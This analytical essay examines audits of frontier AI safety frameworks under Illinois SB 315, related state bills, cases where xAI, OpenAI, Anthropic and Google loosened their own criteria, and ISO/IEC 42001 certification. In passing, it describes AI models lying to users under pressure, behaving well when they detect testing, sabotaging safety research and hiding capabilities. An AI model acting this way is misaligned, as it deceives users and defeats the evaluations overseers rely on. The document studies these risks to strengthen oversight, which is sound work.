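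The ban on misleading statements brings the audit closest to an outside benchmark for safety. A review limited to the framework would ignore our developer's claim that its model could not help anyone build a weapon. An auditor applying Section 10 has to ask whether the claim was true or at least reasonable, which means finding out what the test shows about real work on weapons. But an auditor could easily check this part superficially. A large developer makes many public statements, the law doesn't specify which ones the auditor should examine, and a firm that wanted to keep its client might accept a signed assurance from management.

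Lawyers have summarised the audit's scope differently. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes an audit of compliance with the whole Act, while Wilson Sonsini limits it to the framework requirements. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes auditors "examining model risks and mitigations", which goes beyond the statute's wording.

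The wording best supports a scope between Cooley's and Wilson Sonsini's. The duties to report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor doesn't have to check them directly. But a framework must describe how the developer responds to incidents, and if the developer promises there to report them within 72 hours, the auditor has to check that promise. One clause favours Cooley's reading. It lets developers follow a federal standard instead of the Illinois Act if that standard requires audits of "critical safety incident reporting" equivalent to the Act's own, which suggests that the Illinois audit covers such reporting.

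### Can the auditor judge whether the framework is good enough?

An auditor can quickly confirm that a framework has a passage on each of the ten subjects. Deciding whether each passage describes an approach is harder. If a developer claimed that the vague clause about soliciting expert input describes one, the auditor would have some basis for disagreeing, because the subject listed in the statute is the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of safeguards against them, and the clause mentions neither.

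The law lists what the auditor's report must include, and it neither requires nor forbids an opinion on whether the framework is adequate. The recommendations on that list are about "policies and processes for ensuring compliance", so advice to lower the limit from 50% to 30% would go beyond what the law requires. The developer hires the auditor and would have to agree to pay for that extra work. It might agree if it were confident in its limit, but it would have good reason to refuse if it had chosen a lax one.

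Section 10 mentions adequacy only where it requires the framework to describe how the developer reviews the "adequacy of mitigations". The auditor therefore checks whether the developer did the review it promised, and can report full compliance even if the developer reached the wrong conclusion.

In an extreme case, the auditor could appeal to the law's definition of a framework as a set of protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks. If our developer had promised to withhold a model only if it answered all 200 questions correctly, an auditor could reasonably object that the rule mitigates nothing. That objection would be much weaker against a limit of 50%, which might stop some models.

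The auditor has the most room for independent judgement when assessing internal controls. The report must contain a "detailed assessment" of them, including whether the company has designated and empowered senior people to carry out its duties. An auditor could report that the head of safety has no authority to delay a release, even if the framework never promised such authority. Under the Government Accountability Office's standards, an assessment of controls always includes their design, and an Illinois auditor who followed that practice would go well beyond checking that procedures were followed. Still, the controls exist to make the company follow its framework, so a company with excellent controls could use them to enforce a very high limit.

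### How serious must a breach be?

The report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" and list any material deviations with the reasons for them. The law does not define "substantially" or "material".

Suppose our developer released a model that scored 51%, breaking its 50% rule. One auditor might call the breach immaterial because the difference between 51% and 49% is well within the test's sampling error, so the model may be no more dangerous than one that scored 49%. Another might call it material because the rule exists to stop releases and the company ignored it. The second auditor has the better case, since allowing a company to exceed a limit by a small amount effectively raises the limit. But both auditors have to decide what the rule is for, so even a compliance audit requires some understanding of safety.

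The penalty clause doesn't contain the word "substantially". A developer that breaks its framework can be fined, though the amount depends on how severe the violation was. The attorney general could therefore pursue a breach that the auditor had described as minor, and a developer with a favourable audit report could still be fined.

The law also doesn't specify whether the auditor must give reasonable or limited assurance. Readers can partly tell how thorough the work was, because the report must describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed. It must also name everyone who worked on the audit, and the lead auditor must sign it to certify the results. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who certifies a careless report.

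### What the auditor sees and what others see

The auditor's right to all reasonably necessary materials plainly covers a test log. Whether the auditor may use the model or interview the staff who tested it is less clear, because the law mentions neither. An auditor could argue that rerunning a test is reasonably necessary, but it would have to make that argument to the developer, which is its client.

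The developer may also require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of documents. These restrictions make sense for questions about building weapons, but they make it harder for the auditor to keep the working papers that someone else would need to check the conclusion later.

After receiving the report, the developer has 30 days to post a summary of the findings and a redacted copy on its website. The redaction rules are the same as for the framework, and a developer would struggle to use them to hide that it had released a model before finishing a test. A summary that made a bad report sound good could itself be an unlawful misleading statement.

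State officials can ask for the report, but the developer may make the permitted redactions in their copy too. If officials hold an unredacted copy, the Act exempts it from public-records requests, so legislators evidently expected them to obtain some, perhaps during an investigation. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have let the attorney general request unredacted copies of a developer's records. Without that power, Illinois officials may have to sue or investigate before finding out whether the redactions hid anything important.

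The public may have to wait for the first reports. The duty to follow a framework begins on the same day as the duty to hire an auditor, so there will be little to audit at first. The law also sets no deadline for the audit. A developer that hired its auditor late in 2028 might not publish a report until 2029.

### Who can be the auditor?

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the auditor's pay to the audit's results. These rules exclude an auditor who owns shares in the developer or earns a bonus for a clean report. Because the rules are part of Section 10, the auditor must also check that the developer followed them when hiring the auditor.

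The rules still leave auditors with some financial reasons to please the developer. The developer chooses the auditor, can choose a different one the next year, and doesn't have to change firms after a set period. A firm might also earn more from advising the developer than from auditing it. The law doesn't clearly treat that income as a financial interest, which more naturally means shares or loans. The audit report must disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on the audit and explain how the firm manages them, so readers may learn about the advisory work.

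Auditors must also have experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm could meet this requirement by hiring specialists. In *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*, Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a non-profit that supported the law, said many people expected developers to use the four largest accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). He thought developers might also turn to the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of smaller research organisations that includes METR. A joint team would probably do better than either, especially on claims about risk, because the accounting firms know how to run an audit and the research groups know more about what could make a model dangerous.

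### Generally accepted standards for a new kind of audit

Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" usually refers to the standards for auditing financial statements. No equivalent exists for frontier AI safety, as Bos (2026) told legislators in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on behalf of the trade association NetChoice. She concluded that companies could not comply.

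The phrase could instead refer to general assurance standards such as ISAE 3000, which aren't limited to financial accounts. This reading is more plausible because it gives the phrase a practical meaning, and courts usually avoid interpretations that make a law impossible to obey.

An auditor following ISAE 3000 could not audit against the clause about soliciting expert input as it stands, and would have to turn down the job if too many of the framework's promises were as vague. A developer that could not find a competent firm to audit it would be breaking the law. General auditing standards could therefore push developers to write clearer promises, even though the statute lets them be vague.

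A developer could reply that the legislature told it to describe its approach and told the auditor to check compliance, but did not invite the auditor to reject the description. It could also find a firm that relied on "best practices" and paid less attention to suitability. If the first auditors accept vague clauses in 2028, that could become normal practice.

Two earlier bills addressed the problem of unclear protocols. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, which was not the basis for the state's current law, would have required auditors to report "ambiguous compliance" and any part of a company's protocol too unclear to judge. In July 2025, a California committee proposed that auditors consider whether a protocol was clear enough to support meaningful conclusions. The current Illinois law has no such requirement, but auditors can still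 report that a protocol is too unclear to judge.

No Illinois agency has the power to set standards for these audits or license auditors. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights suggests that the state's emergency management agency issue non-binding guidance on what counts as an adequate audit. The agency does not appear to have done so as of early December 2026. It can recover the cost of administering the Act from large developers, so a lack of money need not prevent it. The attorney general also has some influence, because a developer is liable if it fails to have an audit "as required", and a superficial one might not qualify.

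### The dispute over mandatory audits

California twice considered requiring audits before Illinois adopted them. SB 1047 would have required them and created a state board to issue auditing standards. Its successor, SB 53, gained an audit requirement in July 2025. In *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection defended the requirement by arguing that government should help create markets that serve the public. Audits would have started in 2030 to give auditors time to prepare, and auditors who broke the rules would have faced penalties. The requirement was gone by September, and a later analysis by the same committee lists its removal among changes made to address opponents' concerns.

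Americans for Responsible Innovation criticised the result because enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An audit would find some breaches that nobody had leaked.

New York also dropped an audit requirement. The NYU Stern centre says this followed months of negotiations with heavy industry influence. Accounts of the timing differ. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* listed audits among the bill's duties when it went to the governor in June 2025. The California committee also listed them, but it linked to an earlier version of the bill than the one the governor signed that December, so legislators may have removed the audits before their final vote.

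Trade associations called the audit requirement premature. CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) asked the governor to find out first whether credible auditors existed, what standards they would apply, how the state would keep them consistent and accountable, and whether they needed licences. It pointed to Virginia, which had ordered a study of such questions. The Consumer Technology Association's *Letter to Senator Edly-Allen on SB 315* asked Illinois to wait for results from California and New York.

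Bos also objected that auditors could not apply undefined terms. She asked whether a 0.1% or a 0.01% chance of catastrophe would be "unreasonable". The law that passed does not include the ban on unreasonable catastrophic risk that she was criticizing, so Illinois auditors don't have to decide how much risk is reasonable. The developer sets its own limit, which largely resolves her complaint about vagueness but leaves the acceptable level of risk to the company.

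The shortage of auditors is a more serious objection. The NYU Stern centre replies that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the law will encourage the field to grow. That is just under eighteen months from the governor's signature, far less time than California's committee had proposed. The centre also calls the audit "relatively modest", because it doesn't require a verdict on the model's capabilities or safeguards. An auditor can confirm that a company ran a promised test without waiting for agreement on what makes a model safe. It is harder to prepare in that time for work such as judging whether a company's claims about catastrophic risk were reasonable.

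CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bill and that the state senate passed it 52 to 5. OpenAI supports using the three states' similar laws as the basis for a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The two companies' support is evidence against the claim that no developer could comply, but it is weak evidence that the audits will be demanding, because both already publish frameworks and the law lets them decide how much to promise.

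## How can a developer make its own criteria easy to meet?

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, adopted a rule similar to the invented developer's limit of 50% on a test. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which Gallagher wrote for the Midas Project, presents four cases as evidence that developers do not hold themselves to their own rules. One involves xAI's rule, and the others involve OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Midas Project is a campaign group that tracks AI companies' safety policies and looks for violations, so its cases can show how a developer makes its criteria easier to meet, but not how often developers do so.

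### xAI's limit on lying

In August, xAI (2025) required "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2" on a test called MASK as a condition of deploying a model. For each of MASK's 1,000 questions, testers give the model a reason to lie, then ask it neutrally what it believes. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. A model that answers yes to the tourist and no to the neutral question has lied. xAI treated a tendency to lie as a sign that people might lose control of a model.

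| Model | Date of xAI's report | Dishonesty rate | Against the 50% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% | Under |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | Over |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | September 2025 | 47% | Under |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | September 2025 | 63% | Over |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | November 2025 | 49% | Under |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | November 2025 | 46% | Under |
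| Grok 4.20, single agent | April 2026 | 27%, on a modified test | Under |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 0.67%, with new grading | No limit in force |
| Grok 4.6 | Later in 2026 | 1.90%, with new grading | No limit in force |

xAI reported the 71.9% score six days after the date on its framework. In xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), the company explained that the model was for coding and that it did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant, so the score raised no serious concerns. But in the same document it gave the possibility of general use as its reason for running the test. Gallagher adds that loss of control is arguably a greater danger with coding agents, which take actions as well as answering questions.

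*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, an essay on the AI Lab Watch blog, points out that xAI's limit had no exception for particular uses. But near the end of the framework, xAI said that the benefits of some types of release might outweigh the risks identified by a benchmark. An auditor who treated that sentence as an exception could report that xAI had complied. The better reading is that xAI broke its rule, because it didn't cite the exception or weigh any benefits, and an exception that broad could excuse any score.

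xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) doesn't mention the limit, although the model exceeded it when running without reasoning. An auditor might have found a second breach there. xAI had written in its framework that it used system prompts, the standing instructions it gives a model, to tell its models not to deceive users. It then reported that Grok 4 Fast's prompt had no explicit instruction of this kind, though another passage in the same document suggests that it did. Adding one reduced the rates to 21% with reasoning and 54% without, so the second would still have been too high.

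Both versions of the next model, Grok 4.1, passed even though they lied more often than Grok 4. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports lying rates of 49% and 46%. If the 1,000 questions are a random sample, a model that would lie on 49% of all such questions would fail the test about one time in four.

The AI Lab Watch essay *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that a 50% limit would be far too high even if the test measured the right thing, and doubts that it does. MASK mainly measures whether a model will lie when its instructions push it to, which is different from pursuing secret goals. A model with such goals might behave well because it noticed it was being tested. A low dishonesty rate also doesn't mean that a model is usually honest, because it can refuse, evade the question or have no settled belief. Grok 2 lied on 63% of the questions and was honest on only 14%. xAI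 had not replied to the essay a week after it appeared.

The framework's other numerical limit was stricter. Models had to answer less than 5% of restricted questions about biology and chemistry, but xAI did not specify whether testers would try to trick the model, which could decide the result. In xAI's tests, Grok 4.1's input filter missed 3% of restricted biology questions asked plainly and 20% of those that came with text designed to fool it. These are not answer rates, because the model might still have refused some of the questions that got through, but the first is below the 5% limit and the second is above it.

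In December, xAI (2025) kept both limits in the framework it published to comply with California's law. The following April, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported a much lower dishonesty rate of 27%, but only for the single-agent version. It gave no result for the multi-agent version because the test interferes with the agents' instructions.

In June, xAI (2026) replaced the framework with one that has no numerical limit on dishonesty. The new framework covers more, including harmful manipulation and a safety margin, and xAI promises to release a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. That decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". An auditor could check that somebody had made the judgment, but would find it much harder to show that a model had failed.

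xAI also changed the grading so that obvious role-play no longer counts as lying. This is a sensible correction, since a model playing a zoo employee may not be deceiving anybody. But xAI could have set a new limit to match. Instead, xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) describes the 0.67% rate as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". The rate then nearly tripled to 1.90% for the next model, and nothing in the published framework establishes whether that matters. In xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, the company also reports that the model's knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry is below the framework's safety thresholds, for which the published framework gives no figures. Regulators may have a fuller version, but a member of the public cannot check the claim.

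### OpenAI's ambiguous safeguards

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "high" capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, requires it to put safeguards in place before releasing such a model (Fortune, 2026). The Midas Project accused the company of omitting safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to catch a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do.

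OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but accepted that the wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). It said that a model needed the extra safeguards only if it combined high cyber capability with the ability to act on its own over long periods. It had explained this in the model's safety report. Gallagher notes that OpenAI says it has no robust way to measure long-range autonomy. On OpenAI's reading, the safeguards therefore depend on a condition that it cannot reliably test for, so the company has to judge for itself whether a model meets it.

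Two outside commentators, Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. An auditor who agreed with them would report a breach, while one who accepted OpenAI's explanation would report compliance on the same facts. By ICAEW's test, the rule is probably too vague to use without a written interpretation from OpenAI. An interpretation that the company published alongside the model is weak evidence of what the rule originally meant.

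OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having reached the high threshold, although its safety report said it had no definitive evidence that the model had done so. A company that only wanted to minimise its duties could have withheld the rating and avoided the dispute. The explanation did not settle the matter, and in July Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented the misalignment safeguards, this time for models it used widely inside the company.

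### Anthropic's two documents

The state laws bind a developer only to the framework it publishes under them, so a developer can put its strictest promises in a different document. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy California's law shortly before the law's duties began in January 2026. It kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document, and in February it removed that policy's commitment to pause development.

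Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much thinner than the policy, because it defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to pass. The thinness doesn't prove that motive, since a cautious lawyer might write a similar document for a law that only requires a company to describe its approach.

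Suppose our developer moved its 50% limit into a voluntary policy, and promised in its legal framework only to test models for dangerous knowledge and consider the results. It could then release a model that scored 58%, and an Illinois auditor would have to report that the developer had followed its framework. The auditor could still object if the developer kept telling the public that it never released models above 50%, because the law prohibits misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. If the developer openly dropped the voluntary limit before the release, the auditor could not object on that ground either.

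There is a reasonable case for having two documents. If every promise a company published became enforceable, it would have a reason to publish fewer, and a voluntary policy lets it try out rules that might not work. But readers may assume an audit covers the policy they have heard of, so the auditor should name the document it checked and say that the other was outside the audit.

### Which models do the rules cover?

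On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its safety framework, Google promises new risk evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published any new evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later said that further safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate safety report. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. If so, people had used that model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of an older one.

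The inference is plausible but unproven, since giving the same model more time to reason can also raise its score. This may not matter much, because the promise, as Gallagher quotes it, depends on how much an update improves performance, and a score that more than doubles looks like a material increase whichever model produced it. But Google may still have kept its word, because it promised to evaluate the model and says it did. In a compliance review, an auditor with access to the company's records could check when the tests took place and which model they covered, which is important information that the public cannot get for itself.

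A developer can also limit its rules to models that do not exist yet. xAI's first draft framework (2025), published in February, applied only to future models "not currently in development", so nothing xAI was then selling or building could have broken its rules. xAI promised an updated version within three months but took six months to publish it.

### How outsiders grade the frameworks

People outside the companies have tried to judge whether the frameworks are any good. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposed seven criteria and 21 more specific indicators, with grades from A to F. One criterion, credibility, is how likely a framework is to keep risk acceptably low if the company follows it. Graders look for a plausible explanation of how the company's tests and safeguards would lower risk, evidence for each step, and agreement among experts. Frameworks also earn credit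 for safety margins. The rubric is meant for surveys, expert panels or audits. According to the paper, many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively, so graders may disagree.

Stelling and colleagues used a more detailed method in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the 2025 study that gave G42 its highest marks for external review. They scored twelve companies on 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries, and the totals ranged from 8% to 35%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most scored close to zero on finding previously unidentified risks.

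A company that copied the best practice in the twelve frameworks on each criterion would have scored 52%. This weakens the defence that nobody knows how to write better rules, because a competitor had already written better ones for many of the criteria.

Coggins and colleagues (2025) concluded that OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework "does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices". They classified the text by whether it demands, encourages, discourages or allows an action. They found that it calls for OpenAI to evaluate only a small minority of AI risks and lets the chief executive deploy systems with more dangerous capabilities. An auditor could use the same method before accepting a framework as criteria, since a company cannot breach a sentence that only allows something.

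In the December edition of the *AI Safety Index* (Future of Life Institute, 2025), eight experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to 8 November 2025. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks. For their safety frameworks, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, and xAI and Meta a D+. The three Chinese companies received lower grades, with a D- for Z.ai and an F each for DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. The panel welcomed xAI's numerical thresholds but criticised its framework for not specifying what the company would do when a model exceeded one, as Grok Code Fast 1 had.

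A C+ and a score of 35% give different impressions of the same industry, so the specific gaps that graders find are more useful than the overall marks. Graders can also reward a framework for including a number without checking whether the number is strict. They judge mainly what a company has written, so a company could get a good grade for rules it ignores.

### Does punishing broken promises produce weaker ones?

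If the law punishes broken promises but not weak ones, a developer has a reason to promise less. How strong that reason is depends on whether the developer keeps its promises.

Suppose that a limit of 20% on the danger test would block six in ten of our developer's models, a limit of 50% would block one in ten, and holding back a model costs $50 million. A developer that always keeps its word loses an average of $30 million per model under the strict limit and $5 million under the lax one. A developer that releases blocked models anyway and pays a $1 million fine for each loses an average of $600,000 per model under the strict limit and $100,000 under the lax one. The strict limit costs the honest developer $25 million more per model than the lax one, but costs the developer that pays the fines only $500,000 more.

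Gallagher argues that a maximum penalty of $1 million does little to deter companies worth hundreds of billions. If that is right, the fine alone is also too small to push them into making weaker promises. But raising it to $100 million would make it cheaper to hold back a model than to break the rule. The developer could then save $25 million by choosing the lax limit before the next model arrived. Larger fines would make companies keep their promises more often, but without a legal minimum they would also encourage companies to promise less.

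Anthropic's experience supports part of this argument. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design its original policy, said that the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he didn't think that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that it could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Because the policy was voluntary, the pressure came from the disadvantage of keeping a strict promise that rivals had not made, rather than from a fine for breaking it. Karnofsky's account also suggests that a strict rule can distort the tests, because a company that badly wants to release a model has a reason to conclude that the model is under the limit. An auditor could help by rerunning the tests.

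There is less evidence that legal penalties weaken promises. Anthropic's separate compliance framework fits the theory, but xAI chose to include its 50% limit in a legally binding document. It dropped the limit six months later, when its latest reported score had fallen to 27% and was already under the limit. xAI's new framework also takes much of its language from the EU code, which may explain the redesign better than a wish to avoid California's penalties.

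Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had made their commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. They warn that outsiders cannot easily distinguish this from legitimate adaptation without a record of changes and reasons. But the Future of Life Institute's panel credited xAI and Meta with progress for publishing structured frameworks at all. The state laws are too new to show whether commitments will mostly weaken or improve, though commercial pressure has already weakened one of the strongest voluntary ones.

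Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in 2024 that companies' safety policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". As Gallagher summarises their argument, the investors and computing providers who fund billion-dollar training runs will not tolerate commitments that reduce their returns. OpenAI's decision to rate GPT-5.3-Codex as high-capability without definitive evidence is a small counterexample, because the rating brought duties that the company could have avoided.

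## How does management-system certification treat policies a firm sets itself?

For decades, outside auditors have used management-system standards to check companies against policies the companies wrote themselves. A management system is the set of policies, objectives, responsibilities and checks an organisation uses to manage its work. The best-known standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), some jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO 9001 covers quality, ISO 14001 the environment, ISO/IEC 27001 information security and, since December 2023, ISO/IEC 42001 artificial intelligence.

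All four standards specify which processes a company must have and let the company decide what those processes should achieve. ISO 14001, for example, requires a factory to set environmental objectives and track its progress but imposes no emissions limits of its own, so two factories that pollute very different amounts can both be certified.

ISO/IEC 42001 shares its clause structure and core definitions with the other management-system standards. India's identical edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), defines a policy as an organisation's intentions and direction "as formally expressed by its top management", and notes that the organisation sets its own AI objectives. Effectiveness means the extent to which the organisation carries out its plans and gets the results it planned, so a company with a modest plan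 can have a fully effective management system.

### From scope to certificate

Suppose our developer, whose model scored 49% on the danger test, wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It hires a certification body, an independent organisation that audits management systems. The *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies (NABCB), lists the rules for these bodies clause by clause.

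The developer first proposes a scope, meaning the activities, products and sites that the certificate will cover. If it proposes its customer chatbot but leaves out the training and testing of the model behind it, the certification body should object, because it has to make sure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. It would have less reason to insist on adding an unrelated product.

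Senior managers then write an AI policy. It must suit the organisation's purpose and provide a framework for setting objectives, but the standard doesn't prescribe its wording, as the software vendor 6clicks explains in *How to write an AI policy that meets ISO 42001 requirements*. Our developer could promise to release no model with unacceptable risks, and adopt the 50% limit as an objective.

The company must then assess its risks, using criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. According to IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, it must also assess how its systems could affect individuals and society, including through foreseeable misuse. The company therefore can't ignore the possibility that somebody will use its model to build a weapon, but it decides how much of that risk to accept.

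The company lists the safeguards, or controls, it has adopted in a statement of applicability. The statement also explains why the company has left out any control that appears on the reference list at the back of the standard. The company can also add controls of its own.

The certification body audits in two stages. In stage 1, the auditors study the documents to learn how the company designed its system and whether it is ready for a full audit. In stage 2, they check what staff do, partly to confirm that the company "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures". For our developer, that would include checking that staff ran the danger test and released no model over the limit.

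Auditors return at least once a calendar year, and the first visit must take place within 12 months of the certification decision. These surveillance visits don't have to cover the whole system, but a full recertification audit follows in the third year.

| Step | Criteria from outside the company | Criteria from the company |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | It must include all significant processes and risks | The boundaries of the system |
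| AI policy | What the policy must achieve | The commitments in it |
| Risk assessment | The duty to assess risks and effects on people | How much risk is acceptable |
| Statement of applicability | The reference list of controls | Which controls apply, and why others don't |
| Stage 1 | Which documents must exist | What most of those documents commit it to |
| Stage 2 | The requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 | The policies, objectives and procedures staff must follow |
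| Surveillance | Topics for every visit, such as complaints, internal audits and changes | The objectives against which auditors measure progress |

Auditors who certify a management system assess the firm partly against criteria it wrote itself. The rules for certification bodies define audit criteria to include both the standard and the processes and documentation "developed by the client".

### How far the auditor can question the company's choices

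A certification auditor must check more than whether a company follows its own rules. The auditor must also establish that the company has identified the controls it needs, given its risk assessment, and must point out any inconsistency between its policy, objectives and targets. If our developer's policy promised that its models would give no meaningful help with weapons, the auditor could ask how a limit of 50% supports that promise. An Illinois auditor who checked only whether the developer kept to the limit would not have to raise that question.

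Certification auditors start from the company's own risk assessment. A developer that underestimates a danger will also underestimate the controls it needs, so its controls will still be consistent with its assessment. Auditors also aren't allowed to recommend specific solutions, because that would make them consultants. They could report that a developer hadn't justified a limit it set for itself, but they couldn't tell it what the limit should be.

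Suppose the auditors find that the developer released a model that scored 52%. This is a nonconformity (a failure to meet a requirement), even though ISO/IEC 42001 contains no rule about danger tests. If the auditors classify it as major, the certification body must verify the remedy before granting a certificate, and must repeat stage 2 if it can't verify the remedy within six months. If they classify it as minor, the certification body only has to accept the developer's plan for fixing it.

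The developer has to analyse the cause and propose the remedy itself, which might be to raise the limit to 55%. The certification body should reject that if the cause was that managers ignored the limit, since a new number wouldn't make them obey it. But if the developer also fixed its approval process and gave a plausible technical reason for 55%, the auditors would find nothing in the standard to show that the new limit was too high.

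Certified companies must also tell the certification body without delay about major changes to their management systems. A developer that rewrote its release rules between visits would probably have to report the change, and the auditors could then visit at short notice. This notice is due sooner than the 30 days the state AI laws allow for publishing a material change, but it goes to the certification body, not the public.

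### Who checks the auditor?

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate depends partly on two sets of rules from outside the certified firm. An international committee wrote the standard itself, and other standards set requirements for the bodies that issue certificates. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to bodies that certify any kind of management system, and *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (ISO/IEC 42006, 2025) adds requirements for AI.

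Some of these rules are stricter than the Illinois law. A certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk, while the Illinois law doesn't clearly rule out such paid advice. The body also may not carry out its clients' internal audits, and people who didn't take part in the certification audit must make the certification decision. Under both arrangements, the company still chooses and pays its auditor.

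Certification bodies can also deal with secrecy more firmly than Illinois auditors, who may have to argue with a developer over access. Before the audit, the client has to identify any relevant records, source code or data that it won't show the auditors. The certification body then decides whether it can audit adequately without them. If it can't, the audit must wait until the client arranges access.

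The rules on expertise are less adequate for frontier AI. Each auditor needs at least four years' practical experience in information technology or data protection, at least one year of experience related to AI systems, and 24 hours of training. Team leaders normally need experience of ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but until 2027 they can substitute experience of information-security audits, presumably because so few people have audited AI management systems. An auditor with this background could check whether the developer followed its testing procedure, but judging the test itself takes knowledge of weapons. The certification body can bring in a technical expert to advise the auditors, and it should do so for a frontier developer.

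The third layer is accreditation, in which an accreditation body checks that certification bodies are competent and follow the rules. On NABCB's checklist, the certification body records where its procedures meet each clause, and the board's assessors mark whether they agree. Assessors can also watch an audit in progress. A certification body that approved every client without checking them would risk losing its accreditation.

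Michael Power's criticism applies here too. The certification body checks the company's system for managing risk, and the accreditation body checks the certification body's system for auditing. Each check produces more paperwork and is further from the AI model. Accreditation is still useful against lazy or dishonest auditors, because their clients have no reason to report them.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 certification | Illinois audit of a safety framework |
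|---|---|---|
| Outside standard for the company | ISO/IEC 42001 | Partly present: the law lists ten subjects but no detailed processes |
| Rules for this kind of audit | ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006 | Partly present: the law has short rules on independence, expertise and reporting |
| Supervision of auditors | Accreditation | Missing |
| Acceptable level of risk | The company decides | The company decides |
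| Sanction for a serious breach | Suspension or loss of the certificate | A fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
| What the public can see | The certificate's status and scope, normally on request | A summary and a redacted report |

The Illinois audit is better than certification at informing the public and punishing breaches. But no one makes its auditors work to the same standard, so two auditors could examine the same framework in very different ways. A voluntary compliance review has even less outside structure, unless the reviewer adopts some. Illinois could make its audits more consistent by writing detailed audit rules and licensing auditors, though developers would still choose the limits being audited.

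### What a certificate asserts

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means that a certification body examined a sample of evidence and concluded that the company's management system met the standard within a stated scope. That conclusion includes a finding that the company follows its own policies, apart from any minor lapses it has agreed to fix. The certificate must give the scope, the expiry date and the version of the statement of applicability that the auditors used.

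A management-system certificate doesn't certify a model or any other product, and it has to state that the holder may not use it to label products. ISO has separate rules for certifying products. Under the rules for certification bodies, the audit "is not a legal compliance audit", although the auditors do consider whether the system enables the company to meet its legal obligations. A certificate also doesn't show that the company accepts only low risks or that it performs better than uncertified rivals. Researchers have had to compare the performance of certified and uncertified companies separately.

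Anthropic (2025) announced in January that it had obtained accredited certification, which it called independent validation that it had a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. That description is fair if readers take it to mean that the processes exist and that staff follow them. The certification is not a judgement on the danger thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, because even if that policy was within the certificate's scope, the auditors would have had no outside threshold to compare it with.

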